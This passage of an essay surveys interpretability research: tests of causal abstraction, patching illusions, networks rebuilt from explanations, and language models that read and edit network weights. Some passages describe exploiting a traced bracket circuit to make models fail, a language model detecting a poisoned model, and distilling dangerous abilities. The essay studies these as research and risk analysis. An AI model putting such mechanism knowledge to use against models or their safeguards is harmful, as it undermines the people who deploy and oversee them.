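The two kinds of explanation differ in how far someone editing a network can rely on them. Swapping activations at a perfect placement changes the output as the algorithm predicts, so an editor can use any of the 159, at least for interventions like the ones tested. The test of the 85 circuits gives no such guarantee, because it removed the rest of the network, which keeps running during an edit.

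### When the mapping does the work

Tests by intervention have their own weakness. Language models can complete "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna", a task called indirect object identification. One candidate algorithm for this task has a single internal variable that records whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening pair. To test it, researchers look for a part of the model's activations that plays that variable's role, swap its values between two sentences and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. If it does for every possible swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

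The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites the activations h as new variables. They replace some of these variables with their values from another sentence and convert back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with some variables replaced)

Most studies allow only linear maps, which fits the idea that features are directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

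Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, as long as researchers only swap in values that actual inputs can produce. The theorem has four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
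- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the theorem holds because a layer's activations identify the input. A complicated enough φ can therefore act as a lookup table that takes the input and the swapped variable and returns activations that produce the algorithm's answer.

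Sutter and colleagues then trained non-linear maps on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 to 410 million weights. Only the two largest had learned to pick the right name. Yet the maps reached perfect accuracy at every size on untrained models with random weights. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained 410-million-weight model.

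A person with one of these maps could control which name an untrained network gives, but that ability would come from training the map, not from learning about the network, so it would be closer to fine-tuning than to using an explanation. Limiting φ to linear functions avoids the problem but misses features that are not linear, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complicated a map should be. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even linear maps can partly learn the task.

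### Changing the output through an unused pathway

Even a simple change along one direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units, in which an input x produces

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃

so the output always equals the input. The unit h₁ has no connection to the output, h₂ is always zero, and h₃ does all the work.

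Suppose a researcher runs the network on 3 and patches in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activations before the patch are (3, 0, 3). The runs differ by 2/√2 along v, so the patch adds (1, 1, 0) and produces (4, 1, 3). The output is now 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, as it would be for an input of 5. The researcher might conclude that the network stores its input along v, although the patch did not change h₃. The patch used a difference in h₁, which cannot affect the output, to activate h₂, which is normally inactive.

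One objection is that "dormant" depends on the choice of axes. If the axes are rotated, v takes the role of h₃. Makelov and colleagues accept this for their three-unit network, but answer that in a real transformer the rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream (the vector to which the MLP adds its output).

They found the same illusion in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on the task of choosing between two names. Earlier work had found that the MLP in one of its middle layers contributed little to this task, but they found a direction in that MLP that seemed to carry the order of the names. For comparison, they found another direction in the running list of activations just after that layer. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100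 per cent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | In the MLP | In the running list |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed the part that cannot reach the output, and patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the running list passed both checks. Such illusions may be common, because the MLP has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. The researchers also argue that dormant pathways explain why people can overwrite a fact in a layer that does not seem to store it.

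Patching the illusory direction does change the output, so it is useful to someone who only wants to control the model. Méloux and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues made this point in a 2024 reply, arguing that such explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. Disabling that MLP would probably not remove the behaviour, since the model normally uses a different route. The patch also pushes activations outside their usual range, so its side effects are hard to predict from the model's ordinary behaviour.

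### Worst-case results and ordinary networks

A proof that no method works for every circuit doesn't rule out a method that works for a particular one. Rice's theorem applies to ordinary software too, yet programmers still fix bugs. Gurushankar and Grover also see no natural reason to look for minimal interventions on artificial networks. They were thinking of brain implants, where each site may require surgery, whereas someone editing an open-weight model can change a million weights as easily as one. Their theorem is therefore weak evidence that editing a language model is hard.

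They do show that the undecidability doesn't arise only from their definition. No algorithm can decide, for every circuit whose nodes can take infinitely many values, whether a given node ever becomes active. A developer would need to answer a similar question to rule out a hidden mechanism for misbehaviour. If each of the n nodes has only s possible values, the question is decidable, but the circuit has sⁿ possible states, far too many to check one by one in a large model.

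The theorem about unrestricted maps is an existence proof, and Sutter and colleagues compare the map it constructs to extreme overfitting. Requiring maps to work on new data helps only if the new data are different enough from the training data. Accuracy was low when they tested their maps on names that had not appeared in training, but maps for untrained networks had passed tests on new sentences with familiar names.

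Méloux and colleagues concede that they studied toy networks, but say the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models. Their evidence on this is mixed. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. But networks that learned several tasks had fewer explanations, and language models learn many tasks.

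They also consider whether uniqueness matters. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but give identical predictions. The two explanations of the hand-built XOR network, however, predict different results when someone silences h₃. Silencing it would show that each explanation is incomplete, so for networks like this one, more interventions can answer some questions that the usual tests leave open.

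## Experiments that rebuild a trained network's behaviour from its explanation

Several different explanations of the same network can pass the usual tests, as the XOR networks showed. A tougher test is to build something new from the explanation and see whether it works. Researchers at OpenAI did this with part of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories.

### Curve detectors with hand-set weights

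Ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 respond to curved edges, each at a different angle. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe reading these neurons' algorithm from the network's weights. The layer slides a 5 × 5 grid of weights across the output of the layer before it. In the grid that connects a simple curve detector to a more advanced one at the same angle, the strong positive weights form a curve, so each piece of curve in the right place makes the later neuron respond more.

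Tracing the connections further back shows that the network builds its curve detectors in a few steps. Edge filters combine into rough lines, rough lines into clean lines and small curves, and these into the full curve detectors. Neurons that detect the same shape at different angles have nearly the same weights, only rotated, so someone who understands one mostly understands the others.

Chris Olah then built a new network from the recipe. According to the slides of Olah's talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. Olah set the new network's roughly 50,000 weights without looking at the original values.

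Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the two networks in *Curve Circuits* using artificial curves with a range of radii and angles. The handmade neurons responded to these curves approximately as the trained ones did, but they coped less well with colour and texture, which make little difference to the trained neurons. This gap is significant because hand-written software can find a clean curve in a drawing fairly easily but has always struggled with ordinary photographs, which the trained network handles better. The handmade neurons may fall short because the recipe leaves out many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues say they do not understand.

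Similar responses to drawings also don't show that the rest of InceptionV1 could use the handmade neurons. Testing that would require replacing the original neurons with the handmade ones and measuring how well the network still classifies photographs. Olah's slides report that removing a detector for right-facing animal heads and necks, part of a different circuit in InceptionV1, made the network misclassify animals that faced right.

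The curve circuit is also not "end-to-end", as Nanda points out in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, because its output is an internal neuron and not the network's answer. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found curve detectors beyond the original ten neurons. These filled gaps in the range of angles, and couldn't be seen by studying neurons one at a time. The handmade network was thus a fair copy of the curve detectors that researchers had explained, but they hadn't yet found them all.

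### Addition on a circle

The most complete rebuild of a whole behaviour involves modular addition, which is addition on a circle. On a circle of the numbers 0 to 4, 3 + 4 is 2, because 0 follows 4. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised these quickly, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also began to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed improvement on unseen sums "grokking".

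The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. With five numbers, each step around the circle is 72°, so 3 becomes A = 216° and 4 becomes B = 288°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine:

3 → (−0.81, −0.59)

4 → (0.31, −0.95)

It then combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81

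sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59

The result, (−0.81, 0.59), is the point at 144°, two steps around the circle, so the answer is 2. To turn the point into an answer, the network gives every candidate c, with angle C, the score

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

This equals 1 when C is the right angle and is smaller otherwise. The network repeats the calculation with steps of other sizes and adds up the scores. With five numbers, two step sizes are enough to separate the right answer clearly from all the others:

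| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with 72° steps | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score with 144° steps | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

On a circle of 113 numbers, one step size would leave the best wrong answer with a score of 0.998, barely below the right one. The trained network used five. Its formula for the score of c is approximately

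Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

where αₖ is the strength of each wave. For 55 + 71, which is 13 modulo 113, five waves of equal strength would give 13 a score of 5 and its neighbour 14 a score of about −2.

Nanda and colleagues fitted the five strengths to the network's outputs, and the formula then accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in them. Unlike the unrestricted maps that can find any algorithm in any network, a formula with five adjustable numbers can't memorise 1.4 million output scores. They also replaced or removed parts of the trained network and measured the change in its loss, a measure of error that started at 0.00000024:

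| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple combinations of waves | Rises by 3% |
| Keep only the parts of the MLP's activations that encode cos(A + B) and sin(A + B) | Falls by 77% |
| Replace the final scores with the five-wave formula | Falls by 80% |
| Remove from the MLP's activations the ten directions that the formula uses | Rises to 5.27, worse than guessing |

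The formula did better than the network it described, presumably because it leaves out small imperfections in what the network had learned. This counts as full reproduction, because a person could run the formula on any two numbers without the network, once they had taken the five frequencies and strengths from it.

The formula doesn't give anyone a new ability, though, since a programmer can add modulo 113 in one line of code. It also may not describe another network trained on the same task. *Clustering and Alignment*, a 2024 paper on how such networks learn, describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that transformers learn one of two algorithms for modular addition, nicknamed the Clock and the Pizza. Someone who used the Clock algorithm to plan edits to a Pizza network would be relying on the wrong explanation.

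The explanation was more useful for understanding training. Knowing which waves mattered, Nanda and colleagues could look for them in earlier versions of the network. The waves grew steadily from about the 1,400th pass through the data, long before the sudden improvement on unseen sums. That improvement came while the network was losing what it had memorised, but Nanda and colleagues still could not predict when it would come. Barez and colleagues also cite Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. Varma and colleagues predicted from this account that a network could lose the general solution again, and then confirmed it.

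### Turning small networks into Python code

Both of these rebuilds took a great deal of work by hand. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the process with a method called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one element at a time and keep a running memory:

new memory = f(old memory, next element)

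output = g(new memory)

MIPS searches for the smallest network that does a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without reducing its accuracy. If all the values that the network's memory takes fall into a limited number of tight clusters, MIPS tries to label each cluster with bits or whole numbers. For example, memory values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. These labels turn f and g into tables. MIPS then searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables, and puts the formulas into a Python program with a loop.

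For the addition of binary numbers, the memory formed four clusters, which encoded two bits: the current digit of the answer and the carry. The resulting program is the method children learn at school:

new digit = carry XOR first digit XOR second digit

new carry = 1 if at least two of those three are 1, otherwise 0

To add 3 (binary 11) and 1 (binary 01), it starts with the rightmost digits, where 1 and 1 give 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 1, 0 and the carried 1 give 0 and carry 1 again. The last carry becomes the leading digit, so the answer is 100, or 4.

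The explanation made possible a proof that the network alone could not provide. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a tool for proving things about programs, to show that this adder is correct for any two binary numbers, including those outside the test set.

MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. It failed for two main reasons. In some networks the memory was too noisy, so a few entries in the tables were wrong and no short formula fitted the tables, even where a person could see the intended rule. Other networks stored continuous quantities in memory, for example when tracking which number had appeared most often, and MIPS could not convert these into whole numbers.

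MIPS often failed on tasks similar to ones it solved. It recovered addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7. It could extract the rule for whether the last three bits contain an odd number of 1s, but not the rule for the last four. The success rate is also less impressive than it looks, because Michaud and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves and dropped any that their networks could not learn perfectly. Some of the remaining tasks required remembering only one number, and none required remembering more than 81.

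Michaud and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024. It solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that it missed. This result is weak evidence about today's language models. The comparison was also unequal, because GPT-4 Turbo saw one pair of ten-element lists for each task, while the recurrent networks trained on 4,096 examples at a time for at least 10,000 steps. The researchers claim only that the two methods complement each other.

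A program can reproduce a network's behaviour and still be hard to understand. Michaud and colleagues extracted code from a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list. Without their simplifying step, the program keeps five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483 and mixes them in ways that are hard to follow. With it, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both programs reproduce the behaviour, but only in the second can a reader see how to make it add the last six numbers instead.

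### Language models trained to have simple circuits

These methods depend on finding order in a network that wasn't trained to be orderly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the network simpler from the start. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace.

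The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, an automatic procedure searched for the smallest circuit that performed the task well. On average, these circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

Gao and colleagues tested whether a circuit was both sufficient and necessary for a task. When they froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation, the model could still do the task. When they froze only the circuit, performance collapsed. The first result is partly guaranteed by the search procedure, which selected circuits that work alone. The second is a separate check, and it rules out a complete backup like the one in the hand-built XOR network. They accept that freezing parts at their average is an imperfect test and that full confidence would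 need a stricter one.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. When the model reads the opening mark, an MLP produces two signals. One indicates the position of a quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. With the rest of the model frozen at constant values, a programmer could copy the circuit into a short script, though Gao and colleagues ran it only inside the model.

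A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. The averaging is a weakness because longer text lowers the average. In a ten-token text, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold between them works. But two opening brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should wrongly treat a nested list as flat.

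This happened when Gao and colleagues made the lists longer. They could also cause the opposite error by placing unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list. Long lists also caused the failure in ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits they had not traced. A tester who happened to try long lists could have found the same failure, but Gao and colleagues knew where to look because they had traced the circuit. This matters more for misuse than the rebuilding does, because the attack required only one fact about the mechanism, that it takes an average, and it also worked on models that the explanation did not describe.

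They also used a sparse model to alter an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change, meant to make it end a line with a colon instead of starting a new line, had a weaker effect.

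Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable, and do not expect them ever to match the leading models. Even in these sparse models, interpreting a circuit took a researcher about a day, and the team chose the three circuits it studied closely because they looked simple.

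A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examines single weights. In sparse models, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, which was not true of the ordinary models used for comparison, including Pythia-70m. This strengthens the case that sparse training makes networks interpretable, but also suggests that the method won't transfer directly to the networks people use.

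### Copying a behaviour without explaining it

Distillation can copy a network's behaviour even if nobody has explained it. A second network (the student) trains on the outputs of the first (the teacher) until it gives similar answers to the same inputs. This requires the teacher's answers and enough computing power, but not access to the teacher's weights. The student may be just as hard to understand as the teacher. Gao and colleagues' bridged models also depend on imitation, because part of their training makes mixtures of sparse and ordinary layers match the ordinary model's outputs. The researchers explain the sparse model's behaviour afterwards.

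### How far the successes reach

Rebuilding from an explanation has worked for behaviours that follow a short, exact rule, such as adding numbers or matching quotation marks. The networks were also small. The modular addition transformer has roughly 225,000 weights, judging by its dimensions, and the networks in the MIPS work had a memory of only a handful of numbers. InceptionV1 is a real image classifier, but Olah rebuilt only one of its many features.

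In these cases, people could rebuild the behaviour from the explanation because the rule was short. Putting such a rule back into a network is not very hard. Lindner and colleagues published a tool in 2023 that converts ordinary code into a neural network, and language models can now write some weights directly. Finding a rule that is complete enough is harder. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and they acknowledge that some of that behaviour may have no simple description.

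Published circuits are therefore unlikely to let someone rebuild a dangerous ability from a large model soon. Advice on making a pathogen, for instance, draws on thousands of separate facts. A diagram like that of the Dallas circuit would omit those facts, which would remain in the model's weights. Someone who wanted such an ability in another model would do better to distil it by training that model on the first model's answers, provided the first model would answer their questions.

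## Experiments in which language models read, repair and write network weights

When Olah rebuilt the curve detectors, a person had to understand the original network and then write the program that set the new weights. General-purpose language models can now do some of both jobs. In weight-space programming, a language model reads, repairs or writes another network's weights directly, without gradient training (the usual step-by-step adjustment of weights). This could remove one obstacle to using an explanation, because the person would no longer need the skill to turn it into weights.

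The name comes from *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a post by Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* dates the post to 2 November 2026 and reports that the researchers released complete logs of their experiments. The studies that soon followed are preprints and working notes, so most of their numbers are provisional.

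### The original experiments

Takehi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as rows of numbers and asked about them in plain English. Many were policy networks, which take in the state of a game and choose the next move. Kundu (2026) summarises the results in *Same Fix, Different Weights*.

In the reading task, Astra received the weights of four networks that play simple arcade games and named all four games without a list to choose from. In the repair task, it received a network that drives a simulated car into a ramp and stalls. Astra changed 3.5 per cent of the network's 171,664 weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

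For the writing task, Astra received the rules and source code of miniature arcade games but no data, and it could not test anything. The table compares the scores of the networks it wrote with those of networks trained by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method of learning by trial and error.

| Game | Written by Astra | Trained for 100 million steps | Trained for 500 million steps |
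|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 |

The Breakout result attracted the most attention, but the trained networks it beat were probably weak. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which a well-tuned version of PPO scored about 679 on the same game, though that study may have computed scores differently.

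The result itself held up when Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the Breakout experiment three times, with Astra's networks scoring 514, 550 and 307. They also asked Astra for networks to play two versions of Breakout they had invented, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. Those networks averaged 515, while a network Astra had written for ordinary Breakout scored almost nothing on either. So Astra was working from the source code it had been shown rather than recalling a finished network.

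### What the models could read

The original post reported one to four attempts at most tasks, with no stated grading rules and no controls. Kundu repeated all eight experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on newly trained networks, and wrote the grading rules before each experiment. Some of the networks were untrained, with random weights, and others were copies with their hidden units reordered, which doesn't change a network's behaviour.

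Claude named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts. It always recognised Pong and Freeway, recognised Breakout four times out of five, and never recognised Ms. Pac-Man. It also recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, so it was not simply naming a game for every network.

These networks received the 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of a picture. Claude found the bytes with the largest weights and matched them to memory maps published for some games. In Breakout, for example, byte 99 holds the ball's horizontal position. Kundu describes finding the bytes as reading and matching them to a map as recall. For Ms. Pac-Man, Claude found the important bytes but recalled no map that fitted them.

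Other answers came largely from prior expectation. Kundu added unused inputs and actions to four networks for simple control tasks so that each had eight inputs and four actions. The popular task LunarLander has the same format, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. Kundu calls this a design error. When the networks had ten inputs and five actions instead, Claude named a different benchmark with that format in 21 of 28 attempts. It was right in the other seven, which were the only attempts where it mentioned unused inputs.

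Kundu got a similar result with three small language models, one trained on Python code, one on English and one on Japanese in Roman letters, after removing the layers that connect their activations to particular characters. Claude recognised the structure of a computation much better than the data that had produced it. It guessed that the training data was English in all 15 runs, but its picks always included the attention head that copies repeated text.

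Kundu's prompt did not suggest how to find that head. In every run, Claude multiplied the weight matrices of different heads together, a method that Elhage and colleagues published in 2021. This is relevant to the risks of publication, because someone who has never heard of a published method can now benefit from it by asking a language model to analyse a network.

In another test, Claude had to identify which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, agreed with whatever answer the user suggested. It was right in all six attempts from the weights alone, whereas Astra had failed in all four of its attempts. However, the test used only three pairs of models, and much of their training involved copying a letter or number, which made the difference unusually visible. The attention heads that Claude identified as the source of the behaviour also failed Kundu's check of where the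 behaviour was located. When Claude could observe the models' attention on sentences it wrote itself, all six locations it named passed the check.

Goworek and colleagues also found that Astra's reading of weights was shallow. When they trained networks on three new games, Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed the rules, such as what each action does. A person can see the same layout in a simple heatmap of the first layer's weights. In all 10 runs of a separate test, Astra identified a language model that the researchers had poisoned during its initial training, but it never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour. This kind of detection is useful for deciding which models to inspect, but not for working out what to remove from them.

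The prompt can also supply part of the answer. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* labelled each group of inputs in its games as the player, obstacles or rewards. Network size is another limit. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and Yang that Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. The tractor paper also reports that a network written by a language model steered a real tractor. Both of the network sizes Liu and Yang tested are tiny compared with a language model.

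### Repairs that replaced what the network had learned

Kundu's repair experiments show how a network can start working while its original fault remains. In the MountainCar task, a weak car in a valley must rock back and forth until it can climb the hill on the right. Kundu trained a network that pushes the car right at every step, so the car never gets out. Kundu gave Claude the network's weights, the simulator's source code and one recorded attempt, and Claude had to propose changes without testing them.

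Claude correctly explained that the network always favoured pushing right and that the engine was too weak for this to work. Each of Claude's five proposed repairs succeeded in at least 99.9 per cent of 1,024 test runs. The best changed only 1.5 per cent of the weights.

In most of the repairs, Claude made one hidden unit compute

h = tanh(1000v)

where v is the car's velocity and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. At v = 0.01 the unit gives tanh(10), which is almost exactly 1, and at v = −0.01 it gives almost exactly −1. Further edits turned this into scores for the three possible actions:

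left: −kh, do nothing: 0, right: kh

with k positive. If the car is moving right, h is 1 and "right" wins. If it is moving left, h is −1 and "left" wins. The car therefore always pushes in the direction in which it is already moving, which is the textbook solution. Four of the five repairs cut the other hidden units off from the output, and the fifth simply outvoted them.

The second network controlled a lunar lander that hovered forever. Claude's best repair rebuilt, from memory, a controller that comes with the simulator. The repaired network landed between the flags in 85.6 per cent of runs, compared with 80.3 per cent for the simulator's own controller.

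Claude had little reason to preserve what these networks had learned. The car's network did nothing except push right, and the source code described the task completely, so installing a known solution was easier than correcting a bad one. Diagnosing the network showed what was missing, but the fix came from knowledge of the task. A person who knew the textbook controller could have run it directly, without the network.

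Astra's original repair to the car controller kept more of the trained network. It added a separate pathway that switches off once the car has cleared the ramp, after which the trained network controls the car. This comes closer to changing one behaviour while leaving the rest intact.

Neither experiment shows that a language model repairs networks better than simpler methods do. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) tested ways to repair faults deliberately introduced into transformers. A language model could choose effective repairs, but fixed and scripted methods did about as well under several conditions.

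### Two edits that raised a small model's maths score

The most widely discussed repair was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open-weight language model with about 0.8 billion weights. When it reasons step by step, it often repeats the same passage until it reaches its output limit. This happened on 93 per cent of the problems in MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths questions, and the model scored 7.9 per cent.

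Astra could run the model on a limited number of batches of practice problems. It traced the repetition to one direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 add to the activations. It then removed some of that direction from 64 columns of weights in each layer. *Self-WSP* (2026) describes this kind of edit, which for a single column w is

w′ = w − α(u·w)u

where u is the loop direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets how much of it to remove. In two dimensions, if u = (1, 0), w = (3, 4) and α = 1, the edited column is (0, 4). It can no longer write anything along u, but its other component is unchanged. With 1,024 weights in each column, the edit affected 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model.

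Claude found a different solution when Kundu gave it the same problem. It left the inner layers alone and changed how the model turns its final activations into a choice of the next token. A language model gives each possible token a score z, and the probability of choosing that token is proportional to

exp(sz)

where s is normally 1. If one token's score is 2 higher than another's, it is e² or about 7.4 times as likely. With s = 0.5 it would be only about 2.7 times as likely, so the model would be less certain to continue a passage that it had started to repeat. Claude scaled the scores in this way and also changed the scores of two particular tokens, "Wait" and the marker that ends the model's reasoning.

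| Test | Astra's internal edit | Claude's output edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% → 48.1% | 6.7% → 58.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 13.8% → 67.1% | 11.6% → 68.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% → 62.3% | 22.2% → 54.2% |

Scaling the scores had the same effect as raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. Kundu found that scaling alone raised the MATH-500 score to between 20.9 and 22.1 per cent, which was about a third of the full gain, and accounted for nearly all of the improvement in following instructions. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can change its temperature without editing any weights, so this part of the improvement didn't require weight-space programming.

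Neither edit taught the model any maths. Kundu found that no edit helped Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Goworek and colleagues cite a critic, Pyke, who found that the gain in maths shrinks sharply under other sampling settings. Sato (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology*, had Claude edit Qwen and then tested Qwen on biology problems it could solve by running code. Strictly correct answers rose from 44 to 77 out of 600. The edited model gave a technically correct answer in 64 cases where the original didn't, but in 36 of those the original had computed the right value and failed to submit it properly.

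A successful edit also doesn't show that it acted on the only cause of the looping. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes three further edits meant to improve Qwen's maths, all in layer 23. One changed 1,023 stored values in a single column, and the others changed about one million and two million. As with the hand-built XOR network, researchers can describe the same behaviour in several ways, but here several of the descriptions lead to a working repair.

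Other researchers then repaired the model without using a language model to direct the work. *Tree-Ising* (2026) measures how strongly each MLP writes along the loop direction and uses an optimisation program to choose which weights to change. Its edit beat Astra's on all five maths benchmarks tested, and one version scored 55.1 per cent on MATH-500. The tractor preprint attributes what appears to be the same method to Salloum and Ali, and reports that they designed it from logs released by Takehi and colleagues. If so, the published diagnosis helped other people alter the model.

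The diagnosis may have saved effort, but it was not essential. Claude's repair at the output worked without it, and *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) stopped the loops with very small edits found by gradient training, in a study that cost about $49 in rented computing. The fault in Qwen was also unusually easy to fix, because one tendency spoiled most of its answers. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks and concluded that these models cannot yet patch other language models or distinguish an impossible edit from a difficult one.

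### Rebuilding a network from 200 words

The repairs used explanations to alter existing networks. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a written explanation is enough to build a new network. They had Claude models write small transformers in code, setting every weight without training. After each attempt, a fixed program reported the network's accuracy and the model revised its code. The researchers told the models to aim for high accuracy and weights that a person could understand.

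Claude Opus 5.5 made two attempts at each of 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication and sorting, and four language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. All 26 of its networks for the algorithmic tasks got every one of 2,000 new examples right. For three of the four language tasks, it produced networks that did much better than always giving the most common answer, but no network succeeded at recognising paraphrases.

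The network for the greatest common divisor shows what such a solution looks like. It uses an old method attributed to Euclid, which relies on the fact that any number dividing both A and B also divides their difference. The network repeatedly replaces the pair (A, B) with

(|A − B|, min(A, B))

until the second number is 0. The first is then the answer. For 48 and 18, the steps are

(48, 18) → (30, 18) → (12, 18) → (6, 12) → (6, 6) → (0, 6) → (6, 0)

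so the greatest common divisor is 6. Mehta and colleagues report that a block of just three hidden units carries out each step. One way to do it is with

p = max(0, A − B), q = max(0, B − A), r = max(0, A)

new A = p + q, new B = r − p

For the first step, p = 30, q = 0 and r = 48, which gives 30 and 18 as required.

The network repeats this block 1,000 times, just enough for any two numbers up to 999, since 999 and 1 need all 1,000 steps. Even if it could read four-digit numbers, it would get only as far as (1000, 1) when given 2,000 and 1, and its answer would be wrong. Someone who knows the algorithm can predict this failure without running the network.

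Mehta and colleagues tested whether the networks were understandable by having Claude Opus 5.5 describe the best one for each task in at most 200 words. A fresh session, given only the description and the task, then built a new network. They did this twice for each of the 17 tasks. The rebuilt networks for the algorithmic tasks were again perfect on new examples, and those for the language tasks were about 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the originals on average.

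Perfect accuracy is weak evidence that the description helped, because Claude can write perfect networks for these tasks without one. As a control, other sessions built networks from the task alone. On the algorithmic tasks, networks built from a description had on average 1.74 times as many weights as the original, while those built without one had 2,043 times as many. The descriptions clearly conveyed something about the design, though similar size doesn't prove that two networks work in the same way.

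On the language tasks, the correlation between the predictions of the original and rebuilt networks was 0.74 with a description and 0.51 without one. A good part of the resemblance therefore came from Claude's prior knowledge of the task. For instance, the best network for judging reviews contains 1,515 handwritten word patterns, too many to list in a 200-word description, so a reader who rebuilds it has to supply most of them independently.

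### Whether the models compile known programs

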